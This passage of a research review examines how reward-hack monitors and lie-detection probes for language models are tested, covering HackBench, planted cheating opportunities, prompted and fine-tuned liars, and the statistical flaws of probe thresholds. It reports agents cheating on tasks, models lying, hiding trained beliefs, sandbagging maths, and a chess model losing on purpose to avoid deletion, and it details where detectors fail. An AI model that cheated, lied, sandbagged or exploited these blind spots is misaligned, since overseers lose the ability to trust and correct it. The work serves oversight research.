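Making the monitor fifty times less likely to raise a false alarm would reduce the measured rate by less than half. A monitor that never flagged anything would have a measured rate of zero and appear to be the best.

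The distortion may be smaller in practice. METR had already missed the mislabelled transcripts in its searches, so a monitor might catch fewer than 87% of them. They also probably don't all contain the same kind of misbehaviour.

METR avoids the problem by reporting monitor results only on transcripts that a person has reviewed. This leaves only 1,014 clean transcripts. Even if a monitor raised no false alarms on them, that would only show that its false positive rate is below about 0.3%, which allows up to 30 false alarms per 10,000 honest runs.

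It would take less work to read only the unreviewed transcripts that the monitor flags. In the middle row of the table, the monitor flags about 507 transcripts, of which 430 are real failures and 77 are false alarms. Reading those 507 would recover the true rate of 1% almost exactly. It would also turn up hundreds of natural failures, but only ones that this monitor can detect.

### Inserting a hack into a research transcript

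Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, wanted a wider range of reward hacks than they could collect. They had two models, GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2, work on 13 long machine-learning research tasks, such as training a language model within a fixed computing budget. The agents rarely hacked when the instructions forbade it, and the hacks that did occur were of only a few types, such as inventing results. The researchers therefore drew up a list of eight types and planted them to create a benchmark called HackBench:

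1. They took a transcript of a real run, with the agent's reasoning, its commands and the computer's responses.
2. GLM-5.2 inserted one or more commands that carried out a hack of a chosen type, such as adding the test data to the training data.
3. GLM-5.2 changed any later responses that the hack would have affected, and left everything else alone.
4. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each checked that the inserted commands were a hack and that the later responses were consistent with it. People decided the cases where the two models disagreed.

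Step 3 removes an easy clue. If an inserted command doubles the size of the agent's training data but the computer's next message gives the old size, a monitor could detect the insertion from that mismatch without identifying why the command was wrong.

The method can't remove every inconsistency, because the agent's later commands stay the same and were chosen by an agent that had not cheated. After faking an excellent result, an agent might stop or build on it, but in the edited transcript it carries on as if nothing had happened. This could make a planted hack easier to find, because the hack doesn't fit the rest of the work, or harder, because the agent never refers to it again. The audit can also miss errors, because no person looks at a case if both models make the same mistake.

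HackBench has 128 transcripts with planted hacks and 41 with natural ones. The median transcript is more than a million characters long and has 264 commands, one of which is part of the hack. The monitor has to read the whole transcript and list the hacking commands by number.

Li and colleagues score the answers with F1, which combines precision and recall as in the caption tests. They count both over commands here, so recall is the share of the hack's commands that the monitor returned. They calculate F1 for each transcript and average the results. Claude Opus 5 scored highest with 64.9 out of 100, and five of the other seven models scored between 50 and 62.

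F1 heavily penalises small errors in location when the hack is a single command. A monitor that flags the right command and one harmless command next to it has 50% precision and 100% recall, so its F1 is 67. An average of 65 could come from a monitor that finds nearly every hack but is slightly imprecise about its location, or from one that locates about two thirds of the hacks exactly and misses the rest. The first monitor is much better for checking whether an agent cheated.

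The model that inserted the hacks, GLM-5.2, had the lowest F1 as a monitor, 32.3. The two auditing models scored 52.5 and 50.9. As auditors, they had to judge whether particular inserted commands were hacks, which is much easier than searching a million characters for them. These results suggest that much of the difficulty is in finding the hacks.

Li and colleagues don't report separate scores for planted and natural hacks, and it is hard to infer the gap from the average. About three quarters of the transcripts contain planted hacks, so Claude Opus 5's average of 64.9 could come from scores of 73 on planted hacks and 40 on natural ones, or 57 and 90. They have released the transcripts and labels, so anyone who runs a monitor on the benchmark could easily calculate both scores.

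### Honest transcripts are missing

Every transcript in HackBench contains a hack, so the benchmark can't measure how often a monitor flags an honest agent. A monitor may return an empty list if it finds nothing wrong, but an empty list always scores zero, so flagging something never scores worse than flagging nothing.

The innocent commands in the hacked transcripts do not fill this gap. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one innocent command in a thousand, independently of the others. This sounds excellent, but the chance that it flags at least one command in an honest transcript of 264 commands is

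1 − 0.999²⁶⁴ = 23%

If 10 of 1,000 transcripts contained a hack and the monitor flagged all 10, it would also flag about 230 honest ones, so only about 4% of the flagged transcripts would contain a hack. In practice, false alarms are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure could be much lower or higher. Measuring it requires honest transcripts from the same tasks, and a person would have to confirm that they are honest.

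### Natural hacks that a model could find

The 41 natural hacks in HackBench have a different weakness because of how the researchers found them. GPT-5.6 Sol screened each transcript in eight pieces, and people then checked what it had found. This check removes false alarms but can't recover hacks that the model missed, so the natural part of the benchmark contains only hacks that at least one strong model can detect.

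This is *selection bias*, and it can raise a monitor's measured recall considerably. Imagine that a collection of transcripts contains 60 plain hacks and 40 subtle ones. The screening model finds 90% of the plain hacks and 20% of the subtle ones. The monitor under test is slightly better at both, with 95% and 30%:

| | Plain hacks | Subtle hacks | All hacks | Monitor's recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
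| In the collection | 60 | 40 | 100 | 69% |
| Found by the screening model | 54 | 8 | 62 | 87% |

The monitor seems to catch 87% of natural hacks when it actually catches 69%. The bias could be larger, because this calculation assumes that the two models miss hacks independently within each group, and models with similar training may well miss the same ones. GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the monitors tested on HackBench, where it had the second-highest recall. It had already found every natural hack in the set once, although it read the transcripts in smaller pieces then.

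Selection bias makes natural failures look easier to detect, so it can hide or even reverse a difference in detection rates between planted and natural failures. OpenAI's study of code critics had the same problem, because its natural bugs were ones that a person had already noticed.

Li and colleagues reduced the bias by choosing the screening method that had the highest recall in a pilot study. Searching in several unrelated ways, as METR did, also helps, because a suspicious score can reveal a hack that the agent never mentioned, and a keyword search can find one that didn't raise the score. But these searches would probably still miss a hack that the agent didn't mention and that left the score looking ordinary. People can remove the bias only by reading some transcripts that no search has flagged, as Mohl and colleagues did for flaws in benchmarks, and this is very slow if hacks are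 rare.

### Planting the opportunity

Researchers can avoid having to search for cheating by planting a chance to cheat and automatically recording whether the agent takes it. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) does this with text-based games such as Wordle. The agent gets a simulated file system containing, for example, a hidden file with the solution, or source code with a bug the agent can exploit to win. In two-player games, a file might expose the opponent's instructions. The program that runs the game monitors every action and records a hack when the agent opens the forbidden file or exploits the bug.

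Nobody tells the agent to cheat. No model has to recognise the cheating afterwards, so a subtle explanation in the transcript can't hide it. Such hacks are semi-natural in Belikova and Rykov's terms. Agents cheated in an average of 17% of three-game runs across twelve models and four kinds of opportunity. At that rate, about 580 runs would yield 100 hacks. Agents also cheated more when the games were harder, so testers could collect more hacks by making the games harder, though those hacks may be more desperate.

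Roth and colleagues used the method to compare how often models cheat, but their transcripts could also be used to test monitors. Most runs contain no recorded hack, so those runs would supply the honest transcripts that HackBench lacks.

The labels are certain only about whether an agent did something the program checks for. The program counts an agent as hacking whenever it reads the hidden solution, even if it was just looking through the files and didn't use what it found. The program also records only the kinds of cheating its designers prepared for, so it would label an agent that cheated in another way as honest.

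## Lies told on instruction, and probes that read activations

A cheating agent usually leaves a command that somebody can find, but a lie may leave no evidence in the text, because a false answer reads the same whether the model is lying or mistaken. The model's activations might still differ between the two cases, which is the main reason for trying probes as lie detectors. Testing such a probe requires known lies, and the easiest way to get them is to tell a model to lie.

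### Building the probe

Much of the recent work builds on a recipe that Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) tested in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, applied it to the model Gemma 2 9B as follows:

1. Take about 200 simple factual statements, such as one about the blue whale being the largest mammal.
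2. Give the model each statement as if it were the model's own answer, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a deceptive one.
3. Record the activations at one layer for every token of the statement except the last five.
4. Train a linear classifier to tell which instruction came first.

With the last five tokens dropped, the probe reads activations for "The blue whale is the" but not for the end of the sentence. Those words are identical in both versions, so only the instruction can make the activations differ.

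The classifier is a logistic regression. It turns the weighted sum of the activations into a probability:

P(dishonest instruction) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ·a + b))

Here θ·a is the sum of weights times activations from the first section, and b is a constant. To score a new answer, the tester calculates θ·a for each token and averages the results.

This training set doesn't need to contain any lies, because even a true statement counts as a dishonest example if it follows the dishonest instruction. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probe captures an intention to deceive, but it could also capture some other effect of the instruction. They trained 2,000 probes with different settings and found that the choice of instructions explained 70.6% of the variation in performance, while the layer explained 2.7% and the set of facts 2.5%.

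### A mistake in the threshold

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues chose their threshold so that only 1% of the answers in Alpaca, a collection of ordinary requests and answers, would exceed it. They reported a recall of at least 96% at this false positive rate.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), of the UK government's AI Security Institute, report in *Did you lie?* that they could reproduce that result only by copying an apparent mistake in the released code. The code pooled the tokens from all the ordinary answers and set the threshold at the score that 1% of tokens exceeded. It should have averaged the scores within each answer and set the threshold at the average that 1% of answers exceeded. With this correction, recall (the share of lies caught) on a set of role-play scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%.

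Since recall fell, the corrected threshold must be higher than the original, so the original flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers. Differences in answer length could explain this. Suppose 980 ordinary answers have 200 tokens each, all with low scores, and 20 have ten tokens each, all with high scores. The high scores make up only 0.1% of the tokens, so the score that 1% of tokens exceed is low. All 20 short answers are above it, and the false positive rate is at least 2%.

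The correction leaves the AUROC unchanged because it doesn't alter any scores. It doesn't guarantee a 1% false positive rate outside Alpaca. According to Natarajan and colleagues, earlier tests found that probes of this kind often flag fiction and harmless role-play, and sometimes completely honest answers.

### Varied Deception

Cooney and colleagues built a broader test called Varied Deception. They started with quiz questions and removed those with wrong or ambiguous answers. For each model, they kept only the questions it answered correctly under a neutral prompt, which they took as evidence that it knew the answer. The model then answered each question twice, once after one of 64 instructions that encourage honesty and once after one of 64 that encourage lying. Some of the lying instructions tell the model to lie, while others put it under pressure or give it a role. Half of them also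 tell it to stick to the lie if challenged. This produced about 5,000 samples.

The researchers tested four detectors on 31 models with between 2 billion and about a trillion parameters:

- the Goldowsky-Dill probe
- their own Did-You-Lie probe, which asks the model whether it has just lied and reads the activations at its yes or no
- a classifier that asks 50 unrelated yes-or-no questions after the answer and uses the probabilities the model gives to "yes" and "no"
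- GPT-5.5 Pro as a judge, reading the model's reasoning and answer but not the instruction to lie

All four did better on more capable models. The rank correlations between balanced accuracy and a general index of model capability ranged from 0.41 to 0.71. These are the averages for the models at either end of the index, calculated from the published results:

| Detector | 10 least capable models | 11 most capable models |
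|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.76 | 0.87 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Judge | 0.81 | 0.96 |

The judge's improvement comes partly from differences in which models write out their reasoning. Three of the ten least capable models are older and don't write theirs out. The judge scored between 0.53 and 0.60 on those three and averaged 0.91 on the other seven. The probes' scores are also only loosely related to capability. The Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.89 on the small Qwen3.5-4B and 0.84 on Kimi K2.6, the most capable model in the test.

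Balanced accuracy doesn't show whether the errors were missed lies or false alarms, but it does fix the difference between recall and the false positive rate:

recall = 2 × balanced accuracy − 1 + false positive rate

The Goldowsky-Dill probe had a median balanced accuracy of 0.84. If it flagged 1% of the honest answers, the rate its threshold was set for, it caught 69% of the lies, so almost all its errors were missed lies. If it flagged 10% of the honest answers, it caught 78% of the lies.

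These scores may also be somewhat too high, because the researchers chose each detector's layer and other settings using another 3,000 samples of the same kind, though with different questions and instructions. The same probe had a median score of only 0.52 on models trained to lie.

### Whether an instructed lie is a lie

Smith and colleagues, whose doubts about labelling deception came up in the first section, would question the labels in any test like this. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

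1. Testing a deception detector requires examples that are definitely deceptive and examples that are definitely honest.
2. A false statement is deceptive only if the model believes something else at the time and is trying to mislead somebody.
3. A model may make a false statement by reflex, as part of a role, or because the prompt has changed its beliefs.
4. Questioning the model can't reliably rule these out, because a model that is keeping up a lie may lie again. What it says in another conversation shows only what it believes there.
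5. Researchers therefore don't yet have the examples they need.

A reflex is behaviour that misleads without any plan to mislead, as when a stick insect looks like a twig. One example is a model that denies having an ability it clearly shows elsewhere. The denial may be a habit left over from training to refuse certain requests.

Smith and colleagues take their role-play example from MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie. The model is in charge of security at a facility that has had a breach, and the President asks whether the documents are safe. Gemini 2.5 Pro answered that they were, but it also described itself snapping to attention and keeping its voice steady. MASK labels this answer dishonest. Smith and colleagues doubt that the model believed the situation was real, since its answer reads like a scene from a novel.

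Their example of a changed belief is a prompt telling Gemini that it is Qwen, a model from another company. Gemini then kept calling itself Qwen and was very hard to talk out of it. By contrast, telling it to stop role-playing almost always ended the roles in MASK. If the prompt really changed Gemini's belief about which model it was, then "I am Qwen" was an error rather than a lie.

The argument shows only that tests with doubtful labels can't establish whether probes detect deception. How doubtful the labels are depends on the prompt. An instruction to give a wrong answer to a quiz question is unlikely to change what the model believes, because it implies that another answer is right. An instruction to play a role, such as a conspiracy theorist, might change what the model believes. Because Varied Deception includes role-play prompts, Cooney and colleagues regard it mainly as a way to compare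 detectors.

### Workarounds and a reply

Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem and find them useful but insufficient.

Testers could look for statements that the model believes to be false, whether or not it means to mislead anyone. They wouldn't need to establish intent, but they would still need to establish what the model believes. They could also label an answer deceptive if the model's written reasoning states a plan to deceive. But a model that deceives without writing about it would then be labeled honest, so the test couldn't distinguish a detector of lies from a detector of written plans.

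After training a chosen belief into a model, the tester still has to check whether the training worked. Natural misbehaviour, such as reward hacking, provides actions as well as words to examine, but it usually has more possible explanations than a staged conversation does. Smith and colleagues accept that a probe trained on simple lies might also work on strategic ones, but nobody could demonstrate this without reliable examples. A developer would need such a demonstration before delaying a product because of a probe's score.

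In an online reply, a researcher who works on lie detection agreed that the field has many traps but argued that looking for statements the model believes to be false avoids most of them. The researcher wrote that, for many factual claims, experiments can establish whether a model believes them, and it should then be possible to detect when the model asserts the opposite. Another commenter questioned the distinction between deceiving and playing a deceiver, since a language model may have no "real" character behind the role. On this view, the important question is whether the model would drop the role once the stakes became high.

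The optimistic reply seems right about simple facts. If a model names the correct capital city however the question is phrased, and names a different one only when told to lie, there is little reason to doubt that it knows the answer. But developers most want to catch lies about a model's own aims, which are much harder to check. So a quiz test can show that a probe detects known falsehoods without showing that it detects deception.

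### Personas that state falsehoods

In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) ran a large test of role-play, collecting 8,916 answers from three models. Half were true answers that the models gave as ordinary assistants. The rest were false answers given while playing one of 15 characters, such as a flat-earther, a medieval physician or a Party member from George Orwell's *1984*. The prompts named the character but didn't tell the model what to answer.

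To settle the question of belief, the researchers define a lie as an answer that contradicts what the model consistently says as an ordinary assistant, even if the answer suits the character. They argue that a false answer can harm users whatever the model's internal reason for giving it.

Most of the earlier probes looked good at first, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94. However, every false answer came after a character prompt and every true one after the assistant prompt, so a probe could succeed by recognising the prompt. The researchers therefore placed the true answers after the character prompts as well. They also built a test in which the right answer breaks an instruction. For example, the model must answer in square brackets, but the correct answer to 7 + 6 appears in round brackets and a wrong answer in square ones. These are the AUROCs of some of the probes for Llama 3.3 70B:

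| Probe | Separate prompts | Same character prompt | Right answer breaks an instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill, honest and dishonest instructions | 0.86 | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Goldowsky-Dill, role-play scenarios | 0.94 | 0.82 | 0.39 |
| Did-You-Lie | 0.90 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| DolusChat, pairs of true and false answers | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.03 |
| The researchers' new probe | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.00 |

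An AUROC doesn't separate missed lies from false alarms, but it does limit how few false alarms are possible at a given recall. Suppose a threshold gives a recall of R and a false positive rate of F. Lowering it can only raise recall, so the area under the curve to the right of F is at least R(1 − F). The whole area can't be smaller than that part, which gives

F ≥ 1 − AUROC / R

With an AUROC of 0.33, any threshold that catches 80% of the false answers also flags at least 59% of the true ones. A tester who raised the threshold to avoid these false alarms would miss most of the lies.

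The arithmetic test is the clearest evidence of a fault in the probes. A low score on the character answers could mean that a probe is faulty, or that the model had really adopted the character's beliefs and the probe correctly followed them. The second explanation doesn't apply to a question like 7 + 6. The researchers infer that many probes partly measure whether an answer follows instructions, which usually goes along with honesty in the probes' training data.

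The "same character prompt" column is weaker evidence of how the probes would perform in use. Its true answers are unnatural clean items, because the researchers inserted them and a model playing a flat-earther rarely says that the Earth is round. The new probe also had an advantage, since its training data included correct answers that break an instruction. On Gemma 4 31B, the Did-You-Lie probe scored almost perfectly on all three of the researchers' tests for misleading cues but only 0.17 with the same character prompt. Some other cue must have misled it there, and the researchers expect that more remain to be found.

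### Different types of lie

Natarajan and colleagues also asked whether one probe can detect every type of lie. They wrote instruction pairs for particular types, such as concealment, exaggeration and lying under pressure, and trained a probe on each. They then compared the standard probe with whichever type-specific probe did best on each of ten test sets. Here are the AUROCs for four of them:

| Test set | Standard probe | Best type-specific probe |
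|---|---|---|
| Convincing Game: told to lie about itself | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Sandbagging | 0.52 | 0.66 |
| MASK, known facts: pressured to lie | 0.37 | 0.70 |

The average over all ten sets rose from 0.69 to 0.80. Some of this gain is luck, because the researchers used the test data to pick the best of many probes. When they used separate examples to choose a single probe for all ten sets, the average was 0.72. Knowing the type of lie in advance may help, but a company that doesn't know how its model will lie can't choose the matching probe.

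The Convincing Game comes from *Liars' Bench* (2025), in which Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues collected lies that differ in what they are about and why the model tells them. Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested probes on four of its parts. One part uses models trained to keep a secret. In the other three, Mistral Small 3.1 is told to convince the user of something false about itself, answers a multiple-choice question from someone who claims to be making a weapon, or says whether it knows how to do something dangerous.

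The researchers trained a probe to tell outright inventions from clear truths. They didn't report false positive rates, but the formula above gives a minimum for two of the parts:

| Type of lie | AUROC | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convincing the user | 0.76 | 91% | at least 16% |
| Wrong answer to a dangerous question | 0.64 | 96% | at least 33% |
| Denying dangerous knowledge | 0.14 | 1% | no minimum |

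The probe missed nearly all the denials of dangerous knowledge. On the multiple-choice questions it missed very few lies, but only by flagging at least a third of the honest answers. Recall alone would make it look excellent at detecting these lies.

Moustafa and colleagues then compared probes trained on inventions, omissions, exaggerations and a mixture of all three. No type was consistently the best, and the mixture was never the best. They didn't test whether the differences were statistically significant, so the ranking is uncertain.

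In both studies, probes worked fairly well when the model had been told to lie but did worse than guessing on some lies that nobody had asked for. Pressuring a model to lie is still artificial, but it is closer to a natural failure than instructing it to lie. The difference in results may reflect a gap between planted and natural failures, although the tasks also differ in other ways.

The labels could also be responsible. A model that denies dangerous knowledge may be refusing by habit, as Smith and colleagues describe, in which case the probe was right not to flag a lie. But that can't be the whole explanation, because an AUROC of 0.14 is far below chance, which means the probe consistently gave higher scores to models that admitted what they knew than to models that denied it. Admitting it goes against their safety training, so the probe may be confusing honesty with obedience, as von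 Klinski and colleagues found elsewhere, though nobody has tested that here.

Some of the multiple-choice answers labeled as lies may also not be deceptive. Smith and colleagues found that Gemma 3 27B often gave the wrong letter and then told the user it had done so to obstruct them, so it was hardly trying to deceive them. Cooney and colleagues had a model check the answer key behind the Llama 3.3 70B samples, and it disagreed with the key for 34% of the supposed lies and 13% of the supposedly honest answers. A wrong key doesn't always make the label wrong, because whether an answer is a lie depends on what the model believes, not on what is true. But a model that switches answers on a badly written question may be unsure rather than lying.

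### Lies in a small part of an answer

A quiz answer is short and either true or false as a whole, while a long report might contain one lie among accurate sentences. Parrack, Attubato and Heimersheim (2025) built a test for this "deception dilution" in *Benchmarking Deception Probes via Black-to-White Performance Boosts*. Natarajan and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that probes trained on instruction pairs rely on misleading cues.

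Averaging makes missed lies likely in any case. If honest tokens score h on average and lying tokens score l, an answer in which a fraction q of the tokens belong to the lie has an average score of

h + q(l − h)

Say h is 0, l is 1 and the threshold is 0.4. The probe then flags an answer only if the lie fills more than 40% of it. If the lie is a 20-token sentence, a 40-token answer scores 0.5 and the probe flags it, but a 200-token answer scores 0.1 and the probe misses the lie.

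Using the highest token score instead of the average would catch the sentence in both answers, but it makes false alarms more likely because any honest token could also cross the threshold. Innocent commands cause the same problem for a monitor reading a long transcript. The tester can prevent these false alarms by raising the threshold, but will then miss lies with lower scores.

Natarajan and colleagues found that the choice of tokens explained only 0.6% of the variation between their probes. They compared different stretches of the answer, such as the first five tokens or all but the last ten, but didn't test using the highest score, so their result doesn't settle which method is better for short lies. A tester could compare the methods by planting the same false sentence in longer and longer honest answers and recording, for each method, the length at which the probe stops detecting it.

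## Lies trained into a model

When a prompt tells a model to lie, a probe can react to the instruction instead of the lie. Researchers can remove the instruction by training the model to lie. The resulting model organism lies in reply to an ordinary question. This is closer to what developers fear, a model that conceals an aim it picked up in training. But removing the instruction also removes good evidence that the model knew its answer was false.

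### Whether earlier organisms lied

A model trained to say the sky is green is lying only if it still believes the sky is blue. The training may have changed its belief, which would make the answer an honest mistake. Or it may have taught the model to produce "green" after questions about the sky, without anything inside the model marking the answer as false. Smith and colleagues had warned that both doubts apply to fine-tuned models. In June 2026, Cooney and colleagues looked for evidence of belief in seven families of published model organisms (models deliberately trained to show a failure) and found little in most of them.

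The teams that built three of the model families had checked only that the models behaved as intended. One of these teams wrote that its sandbagging models probably didn't think of themselves as sandbagging. Other teams had tried to establish more than that. In one family, the model gives hints about a secret word that never appears in its training data. The hints identify the word, but the model may have learned which hints to give without representing the word.

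Many researchers had also built their organisms on Llama 3.3 70B, which is unreliable when answering questions about itself. Cooney and colleagues asked the ordinary version yes-or-no questions about hidden goals and deceptive training that it didn't have. It falsely confessed on 17% to 27% of them, depending on the question set. On one set, two ordinary Qwen models confessed to the same behaviours at most 2.5% of the time. If a model can't report its own aims correctly, its denial of a trained aim may be an error rather than a lie. A detector that scored the denial as honest may have been right, even though the test counted it as a miss.

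### Building a model that keeps a secret

Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 organisms of their own. They chose seven behaviours and trained each into two models, Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B, then dropped one of the 14 organisms because it didn't lie consistently enough. Two of the behaviours are secret beliefs, one that the user is female and one that the user is male. A third is deliberately making mistakes on maths questions in English. The other four are adapted from AuditBench, such as inventing citations in answers about AI safety.

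The organism that believes its user is female came about as follows:

1. The researchers wrote an instruction. It tells the model that the user is female, that it should think about this whenever it matters, and that it should adapt its answers without saying why. If the user asks, the model should reason that it knows the answer but that its policy is to deny it, and then deny it.
2. Claude 4.7 Opus wrote about 2,000 questions. Some should bring out the behaviour, and others are borderline cases that show where it stops. The researchers added ordinary trivia questions so that the model would keep answering those normally.
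3. The base model answered all the questions with the instruction in its prompt, writing out its reasoning before each answer.
4. GPT-5.5 made small edits to the transcripts where they didn't quite fit the instruction.
5. The researchers deleted the instruction and fine-tuned the base model on the edited transcripts, so that it learned to behave as if the instruction were still there.

In one example, a user asks the finished model to translate into French a sentence about going to the bakery and being pleased with the trip. The model reasons that the user is female and writes *allée* and *contente*, the feminine forms. When the user asks whether the model thinks she is male or female, it reasons that it knows she is female and should deny it. It then replies that it has no information about her gender.

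The researchers tested detectors on 78 questions about gender, which the model answers with a lie, and 80 control questions about things like the user's age or hair colour. The model doesn't know the answers to the control questions, so its denials are honest.

These organisms still have a lot in common with prompted liars, because every transcript they learned from was acted out on instruction. Cooney and colleagues acknowledge that lies that arise elsewhere in training could look quite different inside a model.

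### Checking the belief

The researchers' main check was to read the model's reasoning and discard any transcript in which it gave no clear sign of the hidden belief. However, step 5 had trained the model on reasoning as well as answers, so the model could have learned to write "the user is female" in its reasoning as another reflex, without believing it.

They therefore also gave the models unfamiliar tasks that call for the belief without asking about it, like the French translation. Averaged over the female and male versions, the gender models built on Qwen 3.5 assumed the trained gender in 60% of cases, and those built on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. The rates needn't reach 100%, since a model can often give a good answer without using the user's gender. Older organisms did worse on the same tasks. One that was supposed to believe the user was female assumed the user was a man 23% of the time,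 and a male version from Liars' Bench assumed the user was a man only 49% of the time.

The maths sandbaggers reasoned about underperforming on 94% of unfamiliar maths questions, including puzzles that disguised the maths in words. This evidence is limited because the figure counts statements in the reasoning, and the models may have memorised such statements from the training transcripts. A feminine ending in French is harder to explain as a memorised phrase. The other seven organisms, adapted from AuditBench, were not tested on unfamiliar tasks, so their reasoning is the only evidence for their beliefs.

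If a model uses a belief while translating, that also doesn't prove the belief is active when the model denies it a minute later. Cooney and colleagues call their evidence probabilistic and accept that some answers labelled as lies may not be lies.

### Lost signal and misplaced thresholds

The researchers ran the four detectors they had used on Varied Deception, their test of prompted lies. They trained the probes and the unrelated-questions classifier afresh for each organism, and again set each threshold so that 1% of ordinary Alpaca answers would exceed it. These are the medians for the three detectors that don't read the reasoning:

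| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted | Balanced accuracy, trained | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The size of the fall is a little uncertain because the prompted figures, which are meant to describe the same base models, don't match the separate results for those two models. Those results are 0.95 and 0.84 for the Goldowsky-Dill probe, 0.93 and 0.88 for Did-You-Lie, and 0.76 and 0.80 for unrelated questions. All three detectors got much worse on either set of figures.

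A balanced accuracy near 0.5 can mean that lies and honest answers get the same scores, so no threshold would help, or that the threshold is in the wrong place. If honest answers score between 1 and 4, lies score between 3 and 6, and the threshold is 8, the detector flags nothing and its balanced accuracy is 0.5. A threshold of 4 would catch most of the lies without a false alarm. The AUROC distinguishes these cases because it depends only on how often lies outscore honest answers.

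It also limits how bad the best threshold can be. Let J be the largest amount by which recall exceeds the false positive rate at any threshold. At a false positive rate of F, recall is then at most F + J, and it can't exceed 1. The area under that ceiling is ½ + J − J²/2, so the AUROC can't be larger than this. Solving for J, and using the fact that the best balanced accuracy is (1 + J)/2, gives

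best balanced accuracy ≥ 1 − √((1 − AUROC)/2)

A detector with an AUROC of 0.75 must have some threshold that gives a balanced accuracy of at least 0.65. The Goldowsky-Dill probe scored 0.52, so a good part of its failure came from the threshold. Did-You-Lie was already at 0.65 and may have had little to gain from a better threshold. For the unrelated questions, the guaranteed minimum is only 0.56. Their AUROC fell from 0.43 above chance to 0.12 above chance, so most of the signal was gone. These comparisons are rough because the formula for the minimum applies to one organism at a time and the reported figures are medians.

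*The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case of a misplaced threshold. One probe ranked Llama 3.3 70B's false denials of dangerous knowledge above its honest answers with an AUROC of 0.94, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of Alpaca answers, it caught none of the 139 lies.

A tester who has no examples of lies can still reset a detector's threshold, using honest answers of the same kind as those the detector will see. This corrects the false positive rate but may leave recall low. When Al Zami and colleagues set thresholds that flagged 1% of each dataset's own honest answers, none of the six detectors they compared caught half of the lies on any of four models.

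### The same secret in a prompt

The trained organisms differ from Varied Deception in two ways at once. The lies come from training, and they are denials of secret knowledge or hidden habits instead of wrong quiz answers. To separate these, Cooney and colleagues put the original gender instruction back in the prompt of an ordinary Qwen 3.5 27B and ran the detectors again:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy | AUROC |
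|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.51 | 0.65 to 0.70 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.85 | 0.90 to 0.93 |
| Judge reading the reasoning | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.96 |

The Goldowsky-Dill probe and the unrelated questions failed even though nobody had trained the lie into the model. Their good results on quiz lies evidently didn't extend to this kind of denial. A tester who saw only the drop in performance from Varied Deception to the organisms might have blamed training for a failure that a different prompt would have revealed without any training.

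Did-You-Lie worked well on the prompted secret, so its drop seems to come from the fine-tuning. In an online summary, the researchers write that the control isolates fine-tuning as the cause, but in their paper they claim only that the results are consistent with it. The paper's more cautious claim is better, because fine-tuning may have made a real lie harder to detect, or it may have turned some of the lies into habits, in which case the probe's lower scores were correct. The control also covers only one secret and one base model.

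### Certifying a lie

The fourth detector, the judge that reads the model's reasoning, had a median balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained organisms, far above the other three.

That comparison is unfair because it favours detectors that work in the same way as the method used to label the lies. Any test of lie detectors has this problem. To label an answer as a lie, the tester has to show that the model believes something else. A method that can show this is already a lie detector, at least in the setting where the tester uses it, so the test can include only lies that some existing method can detect.

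Suppose a model tells 100 lies, and its reasoning reveals its true belief in 60 of them. A judge that reads the reasoning catches 54 of those 60 and none of the other 40. A probe catches 60% of each group. Across all 100 lies, the probe catches 60 and the judge 54. But a tester who relies on the reasoning to confirm that the model lied would keep only the first 60 lies, of which the judge catches 90% and the probe 60%.

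Cooney and colleagues certified their lies in this way, and they say that it partly explains the judge's result. The judge's balanced accuracy of 0.82 is best read as its performance on lies that the model more or less admitted in its reasoning. If the judge flagged 5% of the honest answers, for example, it still missed about 31% of these lies. Some of those misses may again be due to the threshold, which the researchers chose by judgement and didn't tune.

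If a model reasoned privately or kept its aim out of its reasoning, the judge would have little evidence of a lie. The gender organism's denial reads exactly like an ordinary model's truthful answer.

Testers can reduce the bias by confirming the belief with a method that the tested detector can't use. For example, they could establish the belief through French translations and then give the judge only the denials, without the reasoning. This may not remove the bias, because lies that one method can detect may also be easier for other methods to detect. Nobody has measured the size of this effect.

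The tester could also rely on knowing what the model was trained on. This avoids having to detect the belief, but leaves open the original question of whether the training produced that belief.

### Lies under pressure

*Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize* (Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellowship programme, uses lies that models were not trained to tell. The researchers built 12 settings that give a model a reason to say something false. In one, a chess program learns that its developers will shut it down and delete it if its rating goes above 1200. It then picks a losing move in a position where it otherwise finds the checkmate.

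The researchers first asked each question neutrally to record what the model believed, then asked again under pressure and looked for a contradiction. GPT-5 reviewed the results and changed about a quarter of the labels, which shows how doubtful such labels are. In small samples, GPT-5 itself agreed with a human annotator on 60% to 100% of cases, depending on the type of lie.

In most of these settings nobody tells the model to lie, which makes the lies somewhat more natural than those of the 13 organisms. They are still semi-natural at best, because the pressure comes from an artificial prompt and some settings use role-play or an explicit instruction to lie. Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't test the kinds of deception that would matter most in deployment.

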